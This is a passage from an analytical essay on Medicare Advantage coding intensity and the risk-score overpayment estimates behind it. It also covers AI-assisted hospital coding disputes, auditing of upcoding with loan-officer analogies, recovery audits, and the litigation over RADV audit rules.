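Traditional Medicare pays most doctors by the procedure, so outside a hospital stay, recording an extra diagnosis usually earns them nothing. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the health-policy research group KFF, points out that doctors need to record only enough to support the service they are billing for. The same patient can therefore have a shorter list of diagnoses in traditional Medicare than in a private plan.

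The longer list causes overpayment even if every diagnosis on it is true. Medicare calculates the weights from traditional patients' records. Suppose doctors in the traditional programme record vascular disease in only half of the 80-year-old men who have it. The cost of treating the other half still appears in the data, and the model attributes much of it to being an 80-year-old man. A private plan that records every case collects the vascular payment for all of them, plus an age payment that already covers part of the cost.

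Coding intensity here is therefore a difference from traditional Medicare's coding, which is itself incomplete. The same problem can arise whenever an organisation calibrates a score on one group of operators and then applies it to entries from a more thorough group.

### Using changes in enrolment to hold health constant

Private plans and traditional Medicare may attract people who differ in health, so a gap between their average risk scores could reflect health as well as coding. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever coverage they had.

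People's health doesn't change when they switch from one kind of coverage to the other. Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare with an average score of 1.00, and 100 healthy people leave the traditional programme for private plans. The traditional average rises because those who remain are sicker, but the county average stays at 1.00 if both sides code the same way. If private plans score the same person 0.07 higher, the 100 switchers add 7 points to the county's total, and its average rises to 1.007. Private enrolment has grown by 10 percentage points and the county average by 0.007, so the coding gap is 0.007 / 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

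In symbols, with *m* as the share of a county's Medicare population in private plans and *g* as the coding gap:

county average score = score under traditional coding + *g* × *m*

Counties differ in health and scores drift over time, so the regression compares changes within counties, much as Gowrisankaran and colleagues did with hospitals and prices:

*R*(*c*, *t*) = *g*₀ × *m*(*c*, *t*) + *g*₁ × *m*(*c*, *t* − 1) + *a*(*c*) + *b*(*t*) + *δX*(*c*, *t*) + *ε*(*c*, *t*)

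*R* is the average score in county *c* in year *t*, and the last four terms serve the same purposes as in the hospital equation, with counties in place of hospitals.

The equation includes both this year's enrolment and last year's because this year's score depends on last year's diagnoses. Someone who joins a private plan in January still has a score based on what their doctors recorded under traditional Medicare. If coding causes the gap, *g*₀ should be close to zero and *g*₁ should be positive. If a county's patients were instead getting sicker while private plans grew, there would be no particular reason to expect that one-year delay.

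Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's summary of their results, scores grew about 6% faster in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second. The gap presumably keeps widening because a plan has more chances to find diagnoses the longer a person stays.

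The estimate can still be wrong if private plans expand in places where health is about to worsen. An investigator can check whether death rates, which insurers and doctors can't easily alter, follow the same pattern. Doctors may also code all their patients more fully once many have private coverage, and the estimate would then include some of the change in traditional Medicare's records.

The gap varied with the type of plan. Geruso and Layton found more intense coding where insurers and medical practices were more closely integrated. The insurer receives the higher payment, but doctors write most of the records, so the insurer has to persuade them to record more diagnoses. To pass on the incentive, some insurers pay doctors for each diagnosis they confirm from a list the plan has prepared, according to MedPAC, and others give a practice a percentage of the plan's revenue. One company that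 owns medical practices reportedly keeps a dashboard comparing how many chronic conditions each group has identified. An auditor who looks only at the operators' pay could therefore miss the financial interest of the organisation that sets their targets.

### The newest estimate and the insurers' objections

MedPAC uses a simpler method, which can estimate coding intensity for each insurer as well as for the whole programme. It compares the average scores of people in traditional Medicare and in private plans who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether they live in an institution, such as a nursing home. If 78-year-old women living at home without Medicaid have an average score of 1.05 in traditional Medicare and 1.20 in private plans, the estimated coding gap for them is about 14%.

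That was also the overall gap in 2024. MedPAC projects that it will be about 10% in 2026, mainly because Medicare has phased in a new scoring model that drops or limits some of the diagnoses that plans coded most aggressively. By law, Medicare cuts every private plan's scores by at least 5.9%, which still leaves them about 4% too high. That excess is worth $22 billion to the plans this year.

The method's weak point is its assumption that people who match on these characteristics are equally healthy on average. Geruso and Layton didn't need that assumption, because they compared each county with itself. MedPAC's estimate will be too high if private plans attract people who are sicker than their neighbours of the same age, because it will count their extra illness as coding, and too low if the plans attract healthier people. MedPAC tried adding other characteristics, but this made little difference.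 Studies that use other methods have produced slightly higher figures. For example, Jacobs and Layton followed people who switched from traditional to private coverage and estimated a gap of 18.6% in 2021.

Insurers think MedPAC's estimates are far too high. In *MedPAC*, a memo from the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites a study by leaders at CMS that put the excess at only 1.5 to 2%, compared with MedPAC's earlier 10%. However, KFF explains that the CMS study estimated what the excess would have been in 2022 if the new scoring model had already been in force, whereas the 10% is for the old model.

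Using MedPAC's own figures leads to nearly the same answer to CMS's question. The commission estimated a gap of about 17% for 2022, before the mandatory cut, and found that the new model lowered the gap by 8.8 percentage points in 2024. That leaves 8.2%, which the 5.9% cut reduces to about 1.8% (1.082 × 0.941 = 1.018). Four years of growth could plausibly explain the difference between 1.8% and the 4% projected for 2026. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that CMS staff and the commission disagree much less than the memo implies.

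Buck also objects that a change of method nearly quadrupled the estimated overpayment for 2024 although nothing in the programme had changed. But that estimate covers more than coding. Most of the $76 billion that MedPAC projects for 2026 comes from *favourable selection*, in which private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. A change in how the commission measures selection is weak evidence about whether it measures coding correctly.

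A third argument comes from AHIP, the insurers' trade association. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) treats CMS's decision to keep the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9% as a rebuttal of MedPAC's estimates. The decision is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because CMS may cut scores by more but has never done so, whatever the estimate of the gap.

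Insurers have a better case for treating the projections cautiously. In March 2025 MedPAC projected a gap of 16% for that year, and in March 2026 it lowered the figure to 12% because new data showed that the new scoring model had reduced the gap more than expected and that scores had been growing more slowly. Plans may learn which diagnoses pay best under the new model, which would make the 2026 projection too low.

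### What a flat correction does to careful coders

The 5.9% cut applies to every private plan, however it codes. For example, two plans of equal size might have equally healthy members, with an average score of 1.00 in each plan under traditional coding. Plan A records what traditional Medicare would have recorded. Plan B searches for more diagnoses and raises its average to 1.20. Medicare pays $12,000 a year for a score of 1.00.

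| Correction | Plan A receives per member | Plan B receives per member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $14,400 | $13,200 |
| 5.9% for both | $11,292 | $13,550 | $12,421 |
| 9.1% for both | $10,909 | $13,091 | $12,000 |
| Nothing for A, 16.7% for B | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

A flat cut of 9.1% fixes Medicare's budget by bringing the average payment back to $12,000. But Plan A loses $1,091 per member for something it didn't do, while Plan B keeps an extra $1,091 per member as a reward. Plan A would lose even more under a larger flat cut.

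Plan A's obvious response is to code like Plan B, which raises its payment from $10,909 to $13,091 if the cut stays at 9.1%. Once Medicare notices and increases the cut to 16.7%, both plans receive $12,000, and every plan has to search for extra diagnoses just to receive the correct amount. The bank that raises its cut-off from 60 to 63 to allow for shaded figures has the same problem, because officers who entered honest figures now have a reason to start shading them.

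In 2024, about half of the private insurers coded less intensely than the cut assumed, so it left them underpaid, according to MedPAC. They covered only 16% of members. The ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. (A low figure isn't proof of honesty. Some of these insurers may just be bad at paperwork.)

The difference also affects which plans grow, because insurers use part of the money to offer extras such as dental cover. If members choose plans for their benefits, plans that code carefully will lose customers. In an illustration from MedPAC, two plans have the same members and the same costs, but one has a score of 0.97 and the other has raised its score to 1.03 through coding. The first can offer $15 of extra benefits a month and the second $52. A third plan with a score of 0.97 and a top quality rating can offer $49, so aggressive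 coding adds slightly more than a top rating does.

As an alternative, MedPAC suggested sorting insurers into groups with high, medium and low coding intensity and cutting each group's scores by a different amount. Plan A's scores would no longer be cut because of Plan B's coding. But three groups would create two new cut-offs, and insurers would have a reason to stay just below them. The groups would also depend on estimates that can make a plan with unusually sick members look like an aggressive coder.

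### AI tools that suggest the diagnoses

When hospitals do the coding, insurers are the ones who object. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of US health insurers, published an analysis of hospitals that use AI to help with coding. It estimated the added cost to its insurers at about $942 million over two years, with no matching increase in treatment (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

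Some of these tools draft notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Software can then read the notes and laboratory reports and assign billing codes, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Software therefore now helps shape the inputs. A coder who once had to search a chart for a complication can now accept one from a list. If the software tends to suggest higher-paying diagnoses, a hospital's coding can become more profitable without any coder deciding to upcode.

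The association bases its argument on a comparison between hospitals. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would start to diverge from the other. Hashmi acknowledged that some of the difference might be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely.

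A divergence in coding between otherwise similar hospitals would be good evidence that something about their coding had changed. It would be much weaker evidence that the new codes are wrong, because more complete coding would also make the hospitals diverge. Hospitals that buy coding software may also have been trying to increase revenue in other ways. To isolate the software's effect, an investigator would look for two groups of hospitals that coded alike for several years and then diverged shortly after one group installed it.

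In March, the association had already published research attributing $2.3 billion of extra spending between spring 2022 and early 2025 to hospitals' AI-assisted coding, including $663 million for inpatients, according to HFMA (2026), a group of healthcare finance professionals. In a separate calculation, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* examined insurers with about 62 million members, whose inpatient costs rose by about 9% per member from 2023 to 2024. It attributed about a fifth of that increase, or about 1.8 percentage points, to more intense coding without more care. This figure includes coding intensity from any cause, so it isn't an estimate of the cost of AI.

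#### Anaemia without transfusions

The most specific evidence in the March research concerns women giving birth. PYMNTS reported that diagnoses of anaemia caused by heavy bleeding rose sharply at hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI, and that many of the women diagnosed never had a blood transfusion. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that the extra diagnoses added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year.

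A woman who had no transfusion may still have been anaemic, because doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe cases and treat milder ones with iron. Coding specialists also point out in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that this anaemia is a common secondary diagnosis, especially after a caesarean. A hospital that used to record only severe cases and now records mild ones too would produce the same pattern the insurers found.

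Still, the insurers' complaint about the price is reasonable, because the higher payment for a complicated delivery is supposed to cover the cost of treating the complication. If hospitals start coding mild complications that need little treatment, insurers pay extra for care that costs hardly more than before, even though the diagnoses are true. The check against transfusions detects this kind of overpayment better than it detects false diagnoses.

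#### What hospitals and toolmakers reply

Hospitals say the accusations are unsubstantiated and that their patients have become sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which came out a month before the September analysis, attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker and more complex patients. It also cites the case-mix index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. That index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, so it depends on the codes in dispute and would rise whether patients became sicker or coders became more thorough. Expense data are more useful here because adding a code doesn't increase a hospital's nursing costs.

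The American Hospital Association also complains that insurers withhold payment by claiming widespread upcoding, which forces hospitals into long appeals. According to LaPointe, companies that make the tools argue that AI is correcting years of incomplete records and that the billing system is at fault.

Everyone in this dispute has a financial stake. Insurers pay less if people believe hospitals are upcoding, hospitals are paid more if people believe patients are sicker, and toolmakers want to sell software that raises revenue without seeming to encourage fraud. The insurers' position is awkward for those that sell Medicare Advantage plans, because they defend fuller coding when it raises their own payments.

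A fairer test would be the one Gowrisankaran and colleagues used for electronic records. If AI tools make records more complete, hospitals that adopt them should also report more of the hospital-acquired bedsores and infections that cost them money.

### Checking recorded severity against harder evidence

The transfusion check can be adapted to other classifiers. The auditor compares a fact the operator records with something that should accompany it and that the operator can't easily change.

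An overall percentage can hide how much the added cases differ from the earlier ones, so it helps to look at them separately. Suppose a maternity ward with 2,000 deliveries a year records anaemia from bleeding in 100 women, and 40 of them have a transfusion. The next year, after the ward installs a coding tool, it records the condition in 180 women, and 42 have a transfusion. The overall rate has fallen from 40% to 23%, but the 80 extra diagnoses came with only two extra transfusions, a rate of 2.5%. If the extra patients had been as ill as the earlier ones, about 32 of them would have had a transfusion. They were either much less ill or not anaemic at all, and blood test results could show which.

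MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, who used laboratory data and medical records to estimate how common several conditions really were in private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare. After they adjusted for age and sex, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans. Yet in the diagnoses that determine payment, according to Kronick and colleagues, private plans reported obesity 96% more often and a middle stage of kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes really was more common in private plans, so this kind of check can also confirm real differences between patients.

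In another study cited by MedPAC, Meyers and colleagues tracked the diagnoses and treatment of patients in private plans whose family doctor had joined a corporate practice. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five, but they didn't use more care, and a separate risk score based on their prescriptions didn't rise. It is hard to believe that they became a third sicker without needing more appointments or medicine.

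An auditor can also count diagnoses that have no matching treatment. Private plans often ask about members' health during home visits or annual check-ups. In 2022 these assessments identified 17.1 million conditions that counted towards payment, and for 5.7 million of them MedPAC found no other sign that a doctor or hospital had treated the condition that year. Plans also search old medical charts, sometimes with AI, for diagnoses that doctors left off their bills. MedPAC estimates that conditions found only through assessments or chart searches brought plans about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the coding gap.

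Other classifiers need different evidence, and each kind has innocent reasons for a mismatch.

| Operator's entry | Evidence to compare it with | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A loan applicant has low living costs | Payments from the applicant's account over the following months | The applicant's rent went up |
| A foster child has severe depression | Therapy sessions the child attended | No therapist had a free appointment |
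| A caller to a health line has mild symptoms | What doctors found if the caller went to hospital anyway | The illness got worse after the call |

Treatment is poor evidence if the classifier's output determines who gets it. If a high needs score automatically entitles a foster child to weekly therapy, an inflated score will produce the sessions that seem to confirm it. The auditor should then use evidence from before the score was assigned, such as school absences in the previous month.

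It can also mislead when the operator's organisation saves money by providing less care. MedPAC estimates that private plans spend about 18% less on members' medical care than traditional Medicare would. Some members with untreated diagnoses may really be ill and should have been treated. An auditor who only deleted those diagnoses would correct the payment but miss the patients who need care, so a doctor should examine a sample of them.

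Operators will also learn which evidence the auditor uses. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reports that insurers now look for complex diagnoses without the matching treatment, and advises hospitals to base the severity they record on objective clinical indicators. A hospital can do that by coding anaemia only when a blood test supports it, which is what an auditor would want. But if insurers paid for anaemia only after a transfusion, some doctors might give transfusions that patients didn't need. A blood count is a better requirement because it measures the condition directly and does the patient almost no harm.

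## Setting audits and predicting how operators respond

An insurer that checks anaemia diagnoses against blood counts still has to decide how many records to check and how heavily to penalise a hospital when a diagnosis and a blood count disagree. A bank that audits its loan officers faces the same decisions. If it audits too little, officers can still gain from hidden overrides. Clumsy audits may lead honest officers to leave out true facts or avoid difficult customers.

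### How many cases to audit

In the payoff comparison for loan officers, overriding openly became the better choice once the chance of discovering a hidden override exceeded 9%. Auditors miss some hidden overrides, so the bank has to audit more than 9% of cases. If auditors recognise 60% of the hidden overrides they examine, the bank has to audit about 15% of cases, because 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09.

The bank needs this rate only for *exposed* cases, those an officer could gain from changing. An application that scores 85 will pass anyway, and one that scores 20 probably can't be changed enough to pass. If a fifth of the bank's 100,000 applications a year are exposed, auditing 15% of those takes 3,000 audits, or 3% of the total. If the bank spread those audits evenly over all applications, its chance of discovering a hidden override would be only 1.8%, slightly worse than the 2% in the original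 example.

In general:

share of all cases to audit = exposed share × chance of discovery needed / chance that an audit finds the override

| Chance of discovery needed | Chance that an audit finds the override | Share of exposed cases to audit | Share of all cases to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 9% | 60% | 15% | 3% |
| 9% | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| 9% | 8% | Over 100% | Impossible |
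| 5% | 60% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The last row is for a bank that has halved the burden of an open override, so it needs only a 5% chance of discovery.

The chance that an audit finds the override is usually the least certain number. The bank can estimate it by slipping 50 test files with known false entries into the auditors' work. If the auditors catch 30, the estimate is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74%. Depending on the true rate, the bank would need to audit between 12 and 20% of exposed cases.

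The bank can use its entry log to pick out the exposed cases. Applications that failed the first trial and then narrowly passed are obvious candidates, especially if the officer changed a figure that needs no supporting document. But an officer who learns that the bank audits only scores from 60 to 62 can aim for 63, so the bank should also audit a small random sample of the other cases, perhaps 800 of the 80,000. If auditors find many hidden overrides in that sample, the bank has drawn the exposed group too narrowly.

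#### Penalties and false accusations

The 9% threshold assumes a penalty worth five times the outcome the officer wanted. Only taking back the gain is a much weaker deterrent, because an operator who keeps the gain 91% of the time still comes out well ahead. At a 9% chance of discovery, someone who cares only about money would have to lose about 11 times the gain, including the gain itself, before the hidden override stopped being profitable (1 / 0.09 ≈ 11).

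A harsher penalty lets the bank audit less, but it also falls on honest officers whom an auditor wrongly accuses. Suppose auditors catch 60% of hidden overrides and wrongly flag 5% of honest entries. If 10% of the 3,000 audited cases are hidden overrides, the auditors correctly flag 180 cases and wrongly flag 135. If successful audits reduce hidden overrides to 2% of the audited cases, equally skilled auditors correctly flag 36 and wrongly flag 147, so about four out of five accusations are false. An organisation with a successful audit programme therefore has more reason to let operators contest a finding, and should look for further evidence before imposing a severe penalty.

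### Why a payer can't rely on better prices

Setting payments so that nobody gains by exaggerating can't always replace audits. In *Nonresponsiveness, Severity Auditing, and Upcoding Deterrence*, Naegelen and Mougeot proved that if hospitals are to treat severely ill patients more intensively than mildly ill ones, no payment scheme without audits can be sure of deterring upcoding.

A simple example with invented costs shows the difficulty.

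| Patient | Cost of basic care | Cost of intensive care | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | $5,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| Severely ill | $6,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |

The payer offers extra money for a severe case if the hospital provides intensive care. If the extra payment is less than $3,000, the hospital does better by recording severely ill patients as mild and giving them basic care. If it is more than $2,000, the hospital profits by recording mildly ill patients as severe and giving them intensive care they don't need. Every possible payment therefore creates at least one of these problems. A payer that can't check which care the patient received is worse off, because any extra payment then rewards upcoding.

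Audits can remove the incentive to upcode. If the payer offers an extra $3,000, upcoding a mildly ill patient earns the hospital $1,000, so a 10% chance of losing more than $10,000 makes upcoding unprofitable. Naegelen and Mougeot found that a payer can use audits to make severity payments work when the share of mildly ill patients is high enough.

The payer must also keep auditing after hospitals have become honest, which is hard because the audits then recover little. *Upcoding and heterogeneity in hospitals' response* (Milcent, 2016) describes a theory by Kuhn and Siciliani that compares the best prices and audits for a payer that can commit to an audit policy with those for a payer that can't. A bank can have the same problem. Suppose auditing a case costs 60 euros and detects a hidden override 60% of the time when there is one, and each detection saves the bank 1,000 euros. Audits pay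 for themselves only if at least 10% of the audited cases contain hidden overrides, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 60. If deterrence lowers the share to 2%, the average audit recovers 12 euros. A manager who looks only at recoveries will cut the audits, and officers who expect this can wait and then start hiding overrides again.

A bank that can't commit may therefore drift back towards the 10% level. A bank can make its commitment more believable by setting a minimum audit rate for several years and paying auditors for each case they examine, whatever they find.

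### What Medicare's recovery audits achieved

The best evidence on deterrence comes from Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, which Shi studied in *Monitoring for Waste* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024). Four private firms audited hospital claims, each in its own region, and kept 9 to 12.5% of the money they reclaimed. Their software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually read the patient's records. From 2011, the firms could reclaim the payment for a stay if they decided that the hospital hadn't needed to admit the patient. That year, they found no error in 57% of manual reviews, an overpayment in 37% and an underpayment in 6%, according to Shi's 2023 working paper, which is also the source of the detailed figures below.

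Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between regions, before and after 2011. Audit rates changed sharply at these borders, where hospitals under an aggressive firm had neighbours under a more lenient one. For example, one Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.44%, while hospitals across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Simply comparing heavily audited hospitals with the rest would have been misleading, because the firms chose hospitals that looked wasteful. To keep a hospital's own conduct from affecting the comparison, Shi predicted its audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in the same state.

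Hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients by 2012 for each additional percentage point of admissions that the firms audited in 2011. Stays of up to two days, which Medicare suspected most, fell by 4.6%, while longer stays barely changed.

In 2014, Medicare offered to return part of the reclaimed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. Shi calculated the financial results with and without these repayments, and the two sets of results differ slightly.

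| Effect per hospital by 2015 of auditing one more percentage point of admissions in 2011 | If Medicare returned 68% of the money | If Medicare kept it all |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed payments | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings, including admissions deterred | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar Medicare spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
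| Hospitals' costs per $1,000 Medicare saved | $218 | $178 |

Policymakers counted only the reclaimed payments when they assessed whether the programme was worth its cost, so they missed most of its value. The same mistake would lead the bank manager to cut successful audits.

Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5% in 2011 for each extra percentage point in the audit rate, then fell back within about a year. Some of the money probably went to software that checks whether an admission meets insurers' rules. If most of the cost had come from answering auditors' letters, it should have lasted as long as the audits did.

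#### What happened to patients

Fewer admissions could have harmed people who needed care. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred auditors from questioning whether a stay was necessary if it spanned at least two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm was more likely to reach a second midnight than one who arrived at 12:30 am, so the later patient faced a higher risk of an audit. Shi compared Florida patients who arrived within three hours of midnight, before and after the rule took effect.

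Hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the after-midnight patients and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation, which counts as outpatient care. The share sent straight home did not rise. Admissions fell by up to 25% among patients in the middle of the severity range, but hospitals still admitted the sickest. Even in the middle group, patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

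This is fairly good evidence that the audits mostly prevented admissions of little value, though return visits are an imperfect measure of health and the Florida data didn't record deaths. The result also depends on hospitals having a safe alternative to admission. A bank or welfare office may have no equivalent of an observation bed, so if its staff became more cautious, the applicants they turned down could get no help at all.

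The savings would probably be smaller for audits of coding. A hospital that loses the payment for an unnecessary stay has already paid for the patient's care. If an auditor only corrects an inflated code, the hospital usually loses just the extra payment, a weak penalty that does little more than take back the gain.

#### What happened when audits stopped

Admissions stayed low after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014. Shi suggests that hospitals kept using their new software, so an organisation might get lasting results by auditing heavily at first. But hospitals also had reason to stay careful, because Medicare described the pause as temporary and auditors could look back three years.

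The two-midnight rule gave hospitals a more certain exemption from audits. Hospitals appear to have admitted more of the patients who arrived before midnight, whose audit risk had probably fallen. A bank that announces it won't audit loans below 5,000 euros should expect a similar response. Auditing a few small loans and keeping the right to review old ones would be safer.

### Audits of computer-assisted coding

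Audits may also restrain exaggeration that software has made easier. *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) examined systems in which doctors enter orders on a computer and can fill in a patient's record with default templates or copied text. The study used data from four states between 2004 and 2013, according to the Carlson School of Management, where Ganju works.

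In a conference version of the study, Ganju and colleagues found that hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting these systems. Because the recovery audits reached different places at different times, the researchers could also see that hospitals reported less complexity once audits arrived. Pavlou's university estimated the inflated requests for payment at about $1 billion a year in an announcement from its Bauer College of Business.

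Both findings could have explanations other than exaggeration. Order-entry systems can help hospitals record real conditions that they used to omit, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues argued about electronic records in general. Audits may also make some hospitals nervous enough to stop reporting real conditions that are hard to prove, so we can't tell from a fall in reported complexity how much exaggeration the audits prevented.

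If electronic records had led hospitals to inflate their bills, auditors should have found more overpayments at hospitals that adopted them. *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* found little correlation between adoption and the overpayments auditors identified. This supports the fuller-coding explanation, but a doctor who copies an old diagnosis into today's notes also creates the evidence an auditor will look for. A low error rate could therefore mean that the software made the codes more accurate or that it made inaccurate codes harder to detect.

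### Unwanted responses to audits

Operators who expect an audit may document a questionable entry better instead of correcting it. A third of the hospitals in a 2012 American Hospital Association survey had responded to the recovery audits by installing tracking software, Shi reports. Better documentation is useful if it leads to better decisions, and hospitals that already had admission-checking software accounted for most of the change in admissions after the two-midnight rule. The money is wasted if it only produces longer justifications for the same decisions. An auditor can tell the difference by checking whether the decisions changed. If officers' notes on living costs double in length after an audit campaign but the figures remain just as low, the campaign has probably improved only the notes.

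Operators may also move to something the auditors don't check. The rise in observation stays is the clearest example. Hospitals kept the same kinds of patients in the building under a category that the admission audits didn't cover. This seems to have been harmless for the patients. Bank officers who can no longer understate living costs might start overstating job security. An auditor can look for this by comparing the average of every editable input before and after audits begin, including inputs that aren't audited.

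Operators can't easily change every input. A hospital could have escaped audits by recording a 12:15 am arrival as 11:45 pm, but Shi found no bunching of recorded arrivals just before midnight. Staff record the arrival time as soon as the patient walks in, and to cheat they would have had to backdate it. Shi also found no increase in charges, diagnoses or procedures that would suggest hospitals were extending stays past a second midnight.

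The evidence that audits lead operators to record too little is weaker. Auditors found an underpayment in 6% of reviews, so hospitals do sometimes make errors that lose them money, but these errors may have had nothing to do with fear of audits. The fall in reported complexity that Ganju and colleagues found could be partly due to excessive caution, though nobody has measured how much.

Audits will probably lead some officers to leave out true information that is hard to prove. In the loan example, an officer who makes an honest but hard-to-prove entry has a 15% chance of being audited, and the auditor then has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the entry. With a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 0.15 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.375. If the entry matters less than that to the officer, leaving it out is safer. More accurate auditors would reduce the expected penalty for honest officers, but auditing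 half as many cases with double the penalty would leave it unchanged. The bank should also have auditors look for missing facts that would have favoured the applicant, and give them as much credit for finding those as for finding exaggerations.

Finally, operators may avoid cases that are likely to cause trouble. The recovery audits led hospitals to admit fewer moderately ill patients, but the sickest patients were unaffected, and Shi found that heavily audited hospitals near the borders were no more likely to close. Loan officers could turn difficult customers away more quietly, by discouraging them before they apply. When the European bank tightened its cut-off, applications with poor ratings became scarcer, possibly because officers had stopped entering them. That was a response to a stricter rule rather than to audits, but it shows why the bank should compare the number of people who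 enquire about a loan with the number who end up in the system, since an audit of completed applications would miss anyone turned away before completing one.

### Audits of Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, the main dispute is how much a plan should repay when auditors find errors in a sample of its members. CMS's Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) programme looks for diagnoses that a plan has reported for payment but that the medical records don't support.

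Suppose a plan has 50,000 members, and CMS checks 200 of them and finds $40,000 in overpayments, or $200 per member checked. If CMS can collect only what it found, the plan repays $40,000. If it can *extrapolate*, or apply the sample's error rate to the whole plan, it can ask for about $10 million. Without extrapolation, each member has a 0.4% chance of being in the sample, so an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000 costs the plan an average of $12 in repayments. Extrapolation raises that to roughly the full $3,000 if the auditors find every error. The plan then no longer profits from the diagnosis, although it pays no penalty beyond returning the money.

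In 2023 CMS issued a rule that permitted extrapolation and removed an allowance called the fee-for-service adjuster, as Becker's reported in *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*. The argument for such an allowance is that traditional Medicare's records, which CMS uses to set the prices, also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose traditional Medicare records diabetes for 100 people, of whom 90 have it and cost an extra $4,000 each. The extra cost then averages $3,600 per recorded diagnosis. A plan with the same error rate receives $360,000 for 100 diagnoses, which exactly covers the extra cost of its 90 diabetic members. If auditors delete the ten false diagnoses, the plan receives only $324,000 for the same 90 people.

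The example is correct but incomplete. Traditional Medicare also leaves out many true diagnoses, so a fair allowance would have to account for both kinds of error.

On September 25, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule because CMS violated procedural requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). CMS then had to continue its audits of about 550 contracts for 2019 without extrapolation and with the adjuster, as Groom Law Group explained in *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. The ruling came just after CMS announced that it would audit every contract every year instead of a small sample. The law firm Mintz (2025) questioned whether so many audits would be worth the effort if CMS could collect only for the errors in each sample.

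The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's case page, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists briefs up to May 27, 2026, and no ruling by that date. According to RISE's *CMS update*, CMS adjusted its timetable after complaints about the burden and a lack of transparency, and planned to begin auditing payments for 2020 as early as February 2026. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* gives a federal estimate that unsupported diagnoses cost about $17 billion a year.

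CMS proposed new audit rules on November 16, 2026. It estimates that they could bring in an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, and the public can comment on them until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The wider proposal would also require private plans to report doctors and hospitals they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). That could help, because plans see records from many practices, but a plan that earns more from a practice's exaggerated diagnoses has little reason to suspect it.

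Other enforcement has continued during the dispute. The health department's inspector general audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). In August 2026, the Florida medical group The Villages Health agreed to a $542 million settlement. The Justice Department said the group had invented diagnosis codes for patients in private plans from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*, 2026). Large penalties are possible, but we can't infer from these cases how likely a typical plan is to face one.

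Even perfect audits of this kind would leave much of the coding gap, because plans also gain from true diagnoses that traditional Medicare doesn't record. In January 2026, CMS (2026) proposed to stop counting diagnoses towards payment if plans find them by searching old charts and don't link them to a particular visit. It would then no longer matter whether auditors could check those diagnoses.

### When the operator also wrote the file

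RADV audits and most loan file audits compare an entry with notes that the same operator often wrote. They can catch a diagnosis of respiratory failure that the chart never mentions. But they can't catch a diagnosis that the doctor exaggerated in both the claim and the chart, or a second loan that an officer left out of both the application and the notes.

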